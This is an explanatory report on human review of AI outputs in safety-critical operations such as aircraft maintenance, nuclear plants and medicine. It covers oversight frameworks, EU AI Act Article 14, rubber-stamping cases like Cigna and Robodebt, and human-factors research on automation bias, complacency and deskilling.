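# Human Review and Joint Testing of AI in Safety-Critical Operations

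## Human oversight and joint testing in safety-critical work

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people watch what an AI system does, check its outputs, and stop or override it when it goes wrong. In joint testing, several organisations test the same system, or the same kind of system, by a shared method. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe human oversight as a primary means of reducing risk under the European Union's AI Act, but warn that having an overseer does not make the oversight reliable.

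### What makes an operation safety-critical

An operation is safety-critical if its failure could kill or seriously injure people, wreck equipment or property, or severely harm the environment. Cockpit displays, pacemakers and reactor control rooms are the usual examples, but manual work can also qualify. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines a critical maintenance task as one that involves assembling or disturbing any part of an aircraft, engine or propeller, and in which an error "could directly endanger the flight safety".

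Safety engineers require failures with worse consequences to be rarer. They can estimate how often a pump or valve will fail from records of past failures. Aviation engineers do not usually assign a failure rate to software, and rely on disciplined development to prevent mistakes. Machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following written rules, fits this approach badly. EASA names the statistical nature of such programs and the complexity of their models as new sources of uncertainty. In 2024, it planned not to accept machine-learning components in the most critical roles at first.

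Having a person check the outputs is an attractive way to address that uncertainty, and regulators give the check legal weight. In the United States, software that advises clinicians can fall outside the rules for medical devices if it meets certain criteria. One criterion, according to the law firm briefing *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (Covington, 2026), is that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so need not rely primarily on it. EASA (2026) took a similar position on aviation in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, writing that AI tools may need no formal qualification where someone fully and independently verifies their outputs.

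In both cases the regulator sets looser requirements for the software because a person checks its output. If that person would miss most of the errors, the public has lost some scrutiny of the software and gained little in return.

### Informing, recommending and acting

How much safety depends on a human check varies with what the AI does. EASA's guidance gives the example of a machine-learning model that estimates how much corrosion to expect at each point of an airframe, based on the aircraft's history (where it has flown, in what temperatures and rainfall, and with which de-icing fluids). The model could inform the maintenance planner through a weekly report on the aircraft's condition, recommend when to inspect a given area, or act by scheduling the inspections itself.

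The same calculation could be used in all three arrangements, but they differ in how easily a wrong estimate leads to a corroded part going uninspected. If the system only produces a report, the planner still has to draw a conclusion from it and may know something about the aircraft that the model doesn't account for. If the system makes a recommendation, the planner need only agree. If it does the scheduling itself, an error goes into the plan unless somebody happens to notice it.

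Regulators in three industries have drawn up scales that run in this direction. EASA took its scale from a 2000 paper by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, who identified four functions that a machine can take over from a person: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing a course of action, and carrying it out. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set out its levels in its 2023 *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*. For medicine, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a voluntary group of national regulators, proposed a scale in *Software as a Medical Device* (2014).

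| What the AI does | Aviation | Nuclear power | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | Level 1A: supports gathering and analysing information | Level 1, "insight": guidance that would not affect plant safety | Informs clinical management |
| Recommends | Level 1B: supports a person's choice among options | Level 2, "collaboration": a person vets and carries out the recommendation | Drives clinical management |
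| Acts | Levels 2A to 3B: carries out actions, with less and less human authority | Levels 3 and 4: decides and operates, with or without supervision | Treats or diagnoses |

The rows line up only roughly. The nuclear "insight" level covers only uses that would not affect plant safety, so it has no obvious place for a system that only informs an operator about something dangerous. The medical scale ranks software by how much depends on its output. A program that makes a diagnosis is therefore in the same class as one that delivers treatment through a connected device, even if a doctor still writes the prescription.

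The medical regulators' ranking also depends on how serious the patient's condition is. In the grid on the US Food and Drug Administration's page *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device*, software that only informs care is in category I, the lowest, when the condition is serious, and in category II when it is critical. Software that treats or diagnoses ranges from category II for a non-serious condition to category IV for a critical one.

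Machines acted automatically in dangerous plants long before anyone trained them on data. A reactor protection system, for example, starts when a measurement passes a limit that engineers set in advance. The NRC calls this automation. In what it calls an autonomous system, training determines when the system acts and what it does, so a reviewer has no written limit to check its actions against.

Guidance for this end of the scale is recent. The 2024 aviation guidance stopped at Level 2, where a person oversees the system and can override it at any time. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft for comment that extends to Level 3, including operations where the human user is remote or absent.

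### In the loop and on the loop

A human is *in the loop* if an AI output takes effect only after a person approves it, and *on the loop* if the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. If the person does nothing, the work stops in the first case and continues in the second.

This distinction differs from the one between recommending and acting. EASA gives the example of an assistant that configures an aircraft for its approach after the pilot decides. That system acts, but with a human in the loop. A pilot who monitors an automatic landing, and can abort it and go around, is on the loop. The term covers a wide range of attention, since it also applies to an operator who supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert, but who knows much less about each aircraft than the pilot knows about theirs.

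Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) used "human-out-of-the-loop weapon" for a robot that selects targets and delivers force without any human input or interaction. It called these weapons "fully autonomous", along with on-the-loop weapons whose supervision was so limited that in effect nobody was supervising. The US Defense Department's categories were slightly different. According to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), the department called an on-the-loop weapon a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" and counted it as a kind of autonomous weapon whatever the quality of the supervision.

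A person in the loop can be just as nominal. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, describe someone whose job is to approve a decision the computer has already made, which they call a "veneer of human oversight" on an essentially automated process. They think a person in the loop can exert effective control, but only if the designers intend it and can give a substantive argument that their arrangement achieves it. EASA takes a similar view, and told the Asia-Pacific authorities that simply placing a human in the loop "is not enough".

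Some of the confusion arises because the phrase "human in the loop" now covers several jobs. Mitchell and colleagues trace it to three traditions. In aviation, the human in the loop is an operator who must prevent unintended harm, such as a pilot who takes over from a failing autopilot. In the weapons tradition, the human authorises a consequential act, and it matters who decided as well as whether the decision was correct. In machine learning, people label data or rate outputs so that engineers can train a better model, and a single bad label seldom hurts anyone.

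Someone can do one of these jobs well and another badly. An officer may have full authority to refuse a strike but no way to tell that the target is wrong. A radiologist who labels scans very well for a training set, with an hour for each, may still miss things in a busy clinic.

Mitchell and colleagues see all three jobs falling to the same user when the system is an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks. The user has to catch the agent's errors and authorise its actions, and developers may use those approvals for further training. A tired user's careless approval can then count as evidence that the output was good.

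### Why joint testing belongs with human review

In joint testing, two or more organisations share a protocol, data or results to compare or pool their findings. An airline, an engine maker and a regulator might each run the same crack-detection software on the same images. In the nuclear field, the programme for the NRC's *AI Workshops* lists first results from an international benchmark of AI predictions of critical heat flux, the point at which boiling water stops cooling a hot surface effectively.

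Joint tests are relevant to human review because the reviewer is part of the system, and testing the model alone leaves out part of the safeguard.

Official definitions differ on whether a system includes people. European rules for air traffic management, which EASA quotes, define a functional system as "a combination of procedures, human resources and equipment". The standard for systems on board aircraft defines a system only as inter-related items that perform a function, without mentioning people. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human quality controller at the end, which can be treated either as a machine overseen by a person or as a single system that includes the person. They regard this as a choice for management, but one that affects how the line runs.

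Passenger safety depends on how many cracked parts leave the workshop. That number depends on the model, the inspector, and how the model's output changes the way the inspector looks. Medical regulators have recognized this problem but not fully acted on it. The IMDRF lists the user's ability to detect an erroneous output among the factors that affect patient risk, but its risk category depends only on the significance of the software's information and the patient's condition. Two programs can therefore fall in the same category even if doctors readily spot the mistakes of one and almost never spot those of the other.

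### The engine inspector

Suppose an airline maintenance base uses an AI to read 1,000 engine-inspection images a day for cracks. One inspector must sign off each reading before it counts. In the terms above, the AI recommends and the human is in the loop.

The base is imaginary, but EASA's guidance describes a similar case, in which a portable thermal camera reveals hidden damage in aircraft structures. Software marks suspicious areas in the image and adds the type and severity of the damage. The inspector then makes and signs off the final decision on whether the structure is sound, has damage within the allowed limits, or needs a deeper inspection or a repair before the aircraft can return to service.

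Such a tool would make the quality of inspection more consistent, since much maintenance happens at night and human attention varies over the day. But EASA also sees a risk that inspectors will check less thoroughly once they trust the system, especially where it shows no defect. Many inspections exist to find damage before it grows to a critical size, so missing it can be serious. EASA considers these the kind of risks that existing safety management systems already deal with, as long as a human makes the final decision.

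That reply depends heavily on the final decision. The guidance requires the user to show that the trained model correctly classifies every sample in a standard set defined by the aircraft manufacturer. A perfect score is evidence about the model, but the test does not measure how an inspector performs with the model's markings already on the screen.

The inspector at the engine base has 28.8 seconds for each of the 1,000 images in an eight-hour shift, with no breaks, phone calls or second looks. A half-hour lunch reduces this to 27 seconds. If the inspector skips lunch but spends five minutes on each of 20 doubtful images, the other 980 get about 23 seconds each. That may be plenty for a sharp picture of a clean blade, but it may not be enough for a blurred one with a scratch that could be a crack.

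By the end of the shift, the base has 1,000 signatures on file, each recording that an authorised person accepted a reading. The entry looks the same whether the inspector searched the whole image for a crack that the AI had missed, glanced at the marked areas, or signed without looking. If the AI passed one of the 1,000 blades as sound when it was cracked, the signature under that image would not show whether the inspector had looked for the crack.

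## What separates real review from rubber-stamping

The signatures at the engine base show that someone with authority accepted each reading. Whether those signatures protect passengers depends on the inspector's situation, and researchers in law, philosophy, psychology and computer science have tried to explain how.

A review is *real* if the reviewer can detect a wrong output, has the power and time to change it, and does so often enough to reduce harm. *Rubber-stamping* means approving outputs as a matter of routine, so that a wrong output would pass as easily as a right one. This definition of real review covers both the reviewer's capacity to act and the results. Published definitions tend to emphasize one or the other, which matters in some difficult cases.

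### What the reviewer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and identifies four conditions a person must meet to do that.

*Causal power* is the ability to establish "a sufficient causal connection to the relevant aspect of the world". At the engine base, an inspector has it only if refusing to sign keeps the blade off the aircraft. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that lack this connection, such as pressing a broken stop button or objecting in a workplace that ignores objections by default. An option that is only unattractive, such as halting a whole production line, still counts as real.

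*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the decision, though not necessarily everything. The inspector has to know roughly what the software can do, recognise a doubtful reading, and know what will follow from a refusal.

*Self-control* means the reviewer can choose any of the available courses of action and carry it through. Drugs, lack of sleep, or the work itself can take away this ability. If overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander, the oversight becomes ineffective through no fault of the reviewer.

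*Fitting intentions* means that the reviewer wants to reduce the risk while giving suitable weight to other people's interests. A malicious reviewer lacks such intentions, but one with conflicting duties may lack them too. Sterz and colleagues describe a human resources manager who must guard against unfair AI rankings and also invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if the only way to correct unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper.

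Sterz and colleagues count a person as effective who meets all four conditions well enough for the setting, since each condition comes in degrees. They don't specify how well is well enough for, say, an aircraft engine.

On their account, the first three conditions together also make a person morally responsible. So if 28.8 seconds is too short to find a crack in a blurred image, the inspector at the base lacked epistemic access and isn't morally responsible for missing it, despite having signed off. People's own sense of responsibility seems to follow a similar pattern. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than those with a choice.

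### Judging by results

A reviewer could meet all these conditions and still do little good, perhaps because the system's errors are nearly impossible to spot. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a 2025 meeting at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer-science seminars, defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task to an acceptable level. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Under this definition, oversight is effective if it makes harms less likely and less severe.

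Real review can take three forms, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, a person notices a bad output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, people correct the bad outputs and accept the good ones well enough that person and AI together outperform either alone.

The results test counts harm that the reviewer adds. Suppose twelve of the 1,000 blades are cracked and the AI flags ten of them. The inspector finds the two it missed but dismisses three of the flagged cracks as scratches. Three cracked blades then get through, compared with two if the AI had worked alone, even though the inspector caught all of the AI's errors.

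Someone can also improve results without reviewing anything. An inspector who never looks at the screen, but picks one reading in ten at random and sends that blade for manual inspection, would stop about a tenth of the missed cracks and so reduce harm. Gaube and colleagues can exclude this case because their definition also requires monitoring and a reason to intervene. If reduced harm were the only criterion, the case would count as real review.

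The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, distinguishes "meaningful" from "effective" oversight, terms that Sterz and colleagues treat as synonyms. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as *meaningful* if the person is actively involved, can monitor the system in substance, and improves its decisions instead of performing a formality. Oversight is *effective* if it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, above all by preventing or reducing harm. The first term mainly concerns the person's role and the second its consequences. The two overlap, since better decisions are part of the definition of "meaningful", but the distinction still allows for a common situation in which an organisation gives someone a proper job with proper powers and errors get through anyway.

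### Whether the reviewer would have objected

Most of the inspector's approvals are correct because most blades are sound. Whether the review is real depends on what the inspector would have done if the blade had been cracked and the reading wrong.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, developed a theory from this kind of question. They were responding to the debate on autonomous weapons, in which many states and campaigners demanded "meaningful human control" without defining it. They proposed two necessary conditions for such control.

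The first, *tracking*, requires a decision-making system to respond, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. The system includes its human operators as well as its software. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued that a true belief counts as knowledge only if the person would have believed otherwise if the facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate it with software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. The software made no mistakes, but it relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. An inspector who approves whatever the AI marks as sound is in much the same position, and will look just as good until the AI marks something wrongly.

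The second condition, *tracing*, requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Neither group meets both requirements, so nobody is in control. The same could easily happen at an engine base if the vendor's engineers know that the model reads blurred images badly but the inspector, who is accountable for the sign-off, doesn't.

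Meaningful human control is broader than review in that it does not require a person to approve each action. A self-driving car that cannot cope with cyclists, for example, might remain under control if planners give it a separate lane. Meaningful human control also does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of it, and is culpable for that reason.

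### Is the person who signs an overseer?

Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight, although this report has so far called both "oversight". *Control* operates before or during deployment and aims to prevent failures, as when an inspector refuses to sign before the engine flies. *Oversight* either happens afterwards or belongs to policy and governance, and it aims to detect failures, repair the damage, or give people an incentive to avoid the next one. A quality manager who audits last month's signatures is exercising oversight. The two categories overlap, because Manheim and Homewood also use "active oversight" for watching a system live and stepping in, which requires a means of control.

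They regard the ability to detect failures as indispensable, whatever the activity is called. They suggest a crude measure that multiplies coverage (the share of outputs people check), detection (the share of errors they notice in those outputs) and remediation (the share of noticed errors that someone fixes). If the inspector checks every image, notices 80% of the wrong readings and gets 90% of those corrected, the base removes 72% of the AI's errors. If the inspector has time to check only half the images, the base removes 36%.

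Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that a person who must approve every output is part of the process and, in that role, not its overseer.

Baum and Laux describe a person in the loop as a gate that every decision must pass, and a person on the loop as a switch that can redirect a process already running. A mandatory signature is a gate even when people sign carelessly. The usual scales of automation put "the computer acts if the human approves" just one level below "the computer acts unless the human vetoes in time". Baum and Laux see that step as a change in the kind of role the human has, as well as in the amount of machine authority.

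By their definition, an overseer is systematically prepared to consciously monitor operations and intervene where necessary, and is in a position to do so, in order to substantially reduce the risks that AI creates. They hold that this role lies outside the chain of events that normally leads to a decision. Someone who must act before the work can go on is part of that chain, so they may have conflicts of interest and have less critical distance from its mistakes.

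The problem with this claim is that it depends on where one says the process ends. If the process ends with the AI's reading, the software completes it alone, and the inspector is outside it but can correct the result before it takes effect. If it ends with an *accepted* reading, the inspector is part of the process, though the inspector's work is exactly the same. The same problem arises with Manheim and Homewood's quality controller, who can count as part of the production line or as a separate check on it. Baum and Laux themselves accept that their categories depend on where one draws the boundaries of the process.

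Their definition of an overseer doesn't settle the matter either, because an inspector who must sign can be just as well prepared, and just as able to intervene, as one who may only veto. Requiring a signature even has an advantage, because no blade leaves the workshop if the inspector falls asleep.

Baum and Laux reply that one person can hold both roles, and that the roles remain conceptually distinct. The inspector would then sign as a participant and check as an overseer. This is coherent, but it means that a mandatory approver can be an overseer after all. Their argument still supports a warning about independence, which an organisation can address in two practical ways. It can have someone outside the front line look for patterns across many decisions, or build the system to show where the reviewer's judgment departs from an independent benchmark.

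Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, adopt the distinction and conclude that a gate people pass as routine provides no oversight. Their field study suggests that reviewing from outside the process isn't enough either. For three months, eight tutors worked on the loop, reviewing logs of an AI learning assistant's past conversations with students in a statistics course. But the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the tutors' feedback first, so it went into the assistant only once, and the tutors remained unsure whether their interventions mattered.

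The broad agreement among these frameworks is weaker evidence than it looks because they are not fully independent. Kevin Baum co-authored the four conditions, the Dagstuhl definition, the gate-and-switch distinction and the tutor study, and the EDPS takes its conditions from Sterz and colleagues.

### What EU law requires of overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems or market them under their name, to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The article's fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable an overseer to do. The middle column of the table below follows Sterz and colleagues' reading of that list.

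| Capability in Article 14(4) | Condition it serves | At the engine base |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Epistemic access | Knowing that the model reads blurred images badly |
| (b) Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine against other evidence | Epistemic access, self-control | Still searching the images that the AI marked as clean |
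| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Epistemic access | Knowing what a crack score of 70% means |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Causal power, self-control | Rejecting a reading and having the rejection stand |
| (e) Intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt | Causal power, self-control | Stopping the batch when the readings look wrong |

These duties apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider need not implement all five in full for every system. Article 26 requires the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to give its overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

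Sterz and colleagues find two gaps in the list. It has almost nothing on intentions, although the Act's penalties give organisations a reason to comply. It also refers to the system's output but not its input, which a reviewer often needs to judge the output. Sterz and colleagues expect that the courts will have to decide what "effectively" means.

The Act nevertheless goes further than the EU's older data protection law, because Article 14 requires more than a person's presence. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and Baum and Laux point out that, as worded, a perfunctory human approval could be enough to avoid it.

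Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply from August 2026 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed the rules. It was published on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later. Article 14 will now apply to the Annex III uses from 2 December 2027, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as lifts, the date moved by a year to August 2028.

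According to the legal commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the amendment takes machinery out of the full high-risk regime and obliges the European Commission to write the same requirements into the machinery rules, which will therefore set the oversight duties for a factory robot. Civil aviation already has its own sector rules.

### Hard cases

An expert's rate of agreement with a very accurate system does not show whether the expert is rubber-stamping. Suppose a system makes exactly one mistake in 1,000 readings each day, and two experts each disagree with it on one reading a day, so both agree with it 99.9% of the time. The first expert always disagrees with the mistaken reading and catches every mistake. The second disagrees with a reading at random and catches a mistake about once in 1,000 days.

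The first expert may meet all four conditions. The second lacks epistemic access, or perhaps self-control if they have the skill but have stopped looking. Baum and Laux discuss people who watch and deliberately don't intervene, which describes the first expert well. This expert leaves a good output alone but would have resisted a bad one. An override rate can't show whether an expert would have resisted without some knowledge of the system's errors.

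Real review requires causal power, which a reviewer lacks if they can see an error but cannot stop the process. In 2020, the English exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

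From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used a profiling algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had formal authority to override the result, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors, leaving those advisers with little or no practical ability to change the result. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, the system might still have been under meaningful human control if one of those managers understood it and accepted responsibility for its effects. Because their theory concerns whether some human is in control, it cannot be used to determine whether the designated reviewer is.

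A reviewer who sees only the AI's own summary lacks epistemic access, even if the summary is accurate. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe someone who is watching a Wimbledon final between Federer and Nadal and leaves to get a coffee. The viewer returns to see Federer serving at match point and switches off the television, concluding that Federer is the new champion. In fact, rain has stopped play and the channel is showing last year's final. The match later resumes and Federer wins. The viewer's belief was true and reasonable, but it wasn't knowledge, because the screen would have shown the same thing if Federer had lost. Similarly, a reviewer who reads only the AI's summary of a blade inspection can't tell whether the blade is sound or the summary left out a crack.

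A more helpful explanation doesn't necessarily solve this. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. When the software recommended the wrong treatment and explained it simply, the clinicians chose less accurately. Reviewers need access to something the AI did not write, such as the image itself. Article 14's omission of inputs matters most here, because a provider could read the list narrowly and supply only a well-labelled output.

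Review can fail when the reviewer has the authority to decide but spends almost no time on the case, as reportedly happened at the American health insurer Cigna. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer system flagged requests for tests and procedures that Cigna did not accept for the patient's diagnosis. According to former employees, doctors then signed off the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Cigna said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine procedures.

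At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. Even the engine inspector, who is short of time, gets 24 times as long per item. Nobody can read a medical file in a second, so the doctors lacked epistemic access, however skilled or well-intentioned they were. Each denial needed a doctor's signature, which gave them causal power on paper and put them in the loop in the strictest sense, but their approval was still rubber-stamping.

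It is harder to tell from outside whether their intentions also failed. The EDPS concludes that staff intentions did fail in Robodebt, the Australian scheme that compared tax records with welfare claims between 2016 and 2019 and issued debt notices when they differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, and the EDPS believes they had the power and understanding to stop wrong ones. But performance targets rewarded the number of notices, and many employees processed them without proper review. More time per case would help a doctor who has one second to decide, but staff with targets like Robodebt's could have used it to send more notices.

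## Why reviewers stop catching errors

A motivated inspector with good eyesight and enough time may still start missing cracks after a few months of using reliable software. Psychologists noticed this problem in control rooms and cockpits long before either used machine learning, and they have proposed several causes. The causes are easy to confuse because they all lead a person to approve something wrong, but a remedy for one can fail to address another.

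### Wrong prompts and missing prompts

*Automation bias* can make people trust a machine both when it flags a problem and when it doesn't. Acting on a wrong suggestion is an error of *commission*. For example, an inspector rejects a blade because the AI marked a scratch as a crack, even though the image plainly shows a scratch. Missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it is an error of *omission*. For example, the inspector misses a crack the AI left unmarked, having come to treat the AI's marks as a list of places to look and stopped searching the rest of the image.

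Both errors begin as a way to save the effort of checking, since the machine's answer is usually right. The person starts to use that answer in place of the image or the gauges, and so no longer notices when it doesn't match them.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors in an experiment published in 1999. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, 80 students each flew a simple simulator for eight trials of just over eight minutes. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watch four gauges, and press a button at each waypoint on a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended a response. Of 100 events, the aid gave no prompt for six and a wrong prompt for another six. The experimenters told these students beforehand that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always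 accurate.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported that students with a computer aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of them. Those with the aid also followed its wrong prompts about 65% of the time, and only one of them followed none of the six.

The aid was still useful overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. They gained about eleven correct responses where the aid worked and lost about six where it failed. But this total counts every event equally. At an engine base, a missed crack does far more harm than a needless second look, so the same gains and losses could raise the inspector's overall accuracy and still make flying more dangerous.

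On average, the students estimated that about 82% of the aid's prompts were right, when the true figure was 94%, which counts against excessive trust as the explanation for their errors. Both kinds of error were more common among students who felt that the aid had taken some of the responsibility off them. Skitka compares this with the way people make less effort when they share a job with others. The correlation doesn't show which came first, though, because a student who had stopped watching the gauges might well say afterwards that the gauges were the aid's job.

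### Complacency and rare faults

*Complacency* means checking a system less because it has usually been right. After a run of correct outputs, reviewers learn that they find nothing when they check, and they spend the time on other work that needs it, so nobody is checking when a fault occurs. It is hard to talk people out of complacency because each step is a sensible response to experience.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency about automation harms performance. Over four 30-minute sessions, 40 people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions. They had to catch any malfunction the routine missed. For some people, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high, while for others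 the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at catching the malfunctions it missed.

When monitoring was their only task, however, people caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. So complacency in this experiment depended on how people divided their attention when they were busy. An inspector who also has to answer the phone and order parts is probably more at risk than one who only reads images.

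People who read images all day lose attention when they rarely find anything, and then they miss the rare signal. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, cited studies going back to 1950 for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. This *decline of vigilance* can occur even in reviewers who don't trust the machine.

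The more accurate the AI is, the longer an inspector waits between its errors. If the AI misses two cracked blades in 1,000, the inspector comes across a missed crack about once every four hours, or once a shift if it misses only one. The people who did so well at monitoring in 1993 worked in half-hour sessions, so their results are weak evidence of how people perform in the seventh hour of a shift in which nothing has gone wrong.

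Later research broadly confirmed these results. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that experts are susceptible to both complacency and automation bias. They also concluded that practice alone does not overcome complacency and that training does not prevent automation bias, though it may reduce it. In a follow-up by Skitka, students taught about the bias beforehand followed an average of 2.6 of six wrong prompts, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many events that the system did not announce.

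It is less certain how strongly the bias affects people doing their own jobs. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), which covers AI systems that give reasons for their outputs, lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. The evidence of bias was much weaker in studies where experts did realistic work, which included all four that found none.

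Professional stakes probably help, but they don't guarantee that reviewers will catch errors. Aviation Today describes simulator trials in which nearly every pilot shut down an engine after a false fire message. The experimenters had reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire, and the pilots said afterwards that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose one.

### Haste and first impressions

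Time pressure discourages reviewers from correcting outputs. Approving an output usually takes one click, while correcting it means finding the fault, working out the right answer and perhaps explaining the change to someone. A reviewer who is short of time will spend less of it on outputs that seem unlikely to contain mistakes, and with a good system that is nearly all of them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The experiment varied effort, not deadlines, but a deadline leaves reviewers less time for corrections that take extra effort.

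*Anchoring* can mislead even a reviewer who is in no hurry. Someone who sees an answer before the evidence tends to start from that answer, look for signs that fit it, and adjust too little. Mitchell and colleagues note that people agree with an AI's decision more often if they see it before forming their own. An inspector who first sees the label "sound" may study a faint crack for a full minute and decide that it is a scratch. More time would not necessarily help, because the label has already affected how the inspector sees it.

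### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about industrial plants. She begins with designers who consider operators unreliable and therefore automate everything they can. The operators are left with the tasks the designers could not automate. In practice, they watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

To take over, operators need practised manual skills, knowledge of how the plant behaves, and an up-to-date picture of what it is doing. They would acquire all of these by running the plant, which they no longer do. They are therefore less skilled when they take over, even though something is wrong and the work requires more skill than usual.

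Bainbridge illustrates this with a simple adjustment. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. Someone who has spent years only monitoring may have become a novice again, and may be unable to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own corrections. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm doesn't have time to do that.

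She concludes that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training operators. *Deskilling*, a person's loss of ability at a task after a machine takes over part of it, is thus partly a result of the machine working well.

This argument is strong, but in 1983 it rested on little direct measurement. The studies of adjustments compared experienced operators with inexperienced ones rather than following the same people before and after automation. Bainbridge inferred the decline from the general fact that physical skills fade without use. She also reported concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Some operators evidently felt the loss themselves, since at one plant she knew of, they switched the process to manual at night unless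 managers were present.

Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI, claiming that overseeing an agent gradually weakens the abilities that oversight needs. They wrote a position paper, and some of its evidence is indirect. For example, they cite early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model, but these findings do not measure how well anyone catches errors.

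Bainbridge also argued that a person who monitors a computer's decisions has been given "an impossible task". A company installs the computer because it makes certain decisions better than people do, then asks a person to check them. The person cannot redo the decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* illustrates the same problem with an imaginary diagnostic program that is right in 90% of cases, used by doctors who are right in 80%. If the doctors overrule the program every time they disagree with it, accuracy falls to 80%. To do better than the program alone, they must know when to overrule it.

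"Impossible" is too strong for much of the work this report covers. The engine inspector can look at the blade, and may recognise a kind of crack that the software misses, even if the inspector is worse than the software on average. The word fits better where the reviewer has no independent way to judge the answer.

### What AI agents change

In the classic experiments, the machine gave a short prompt, and a gauge showed whether the prompt was right. Generative AI produces text or code with plausible reasons for it, and an agent may take dozens of steps before anyone looks at the result. The reviewer then has a lot of evidence to read, much of it written by the agent.

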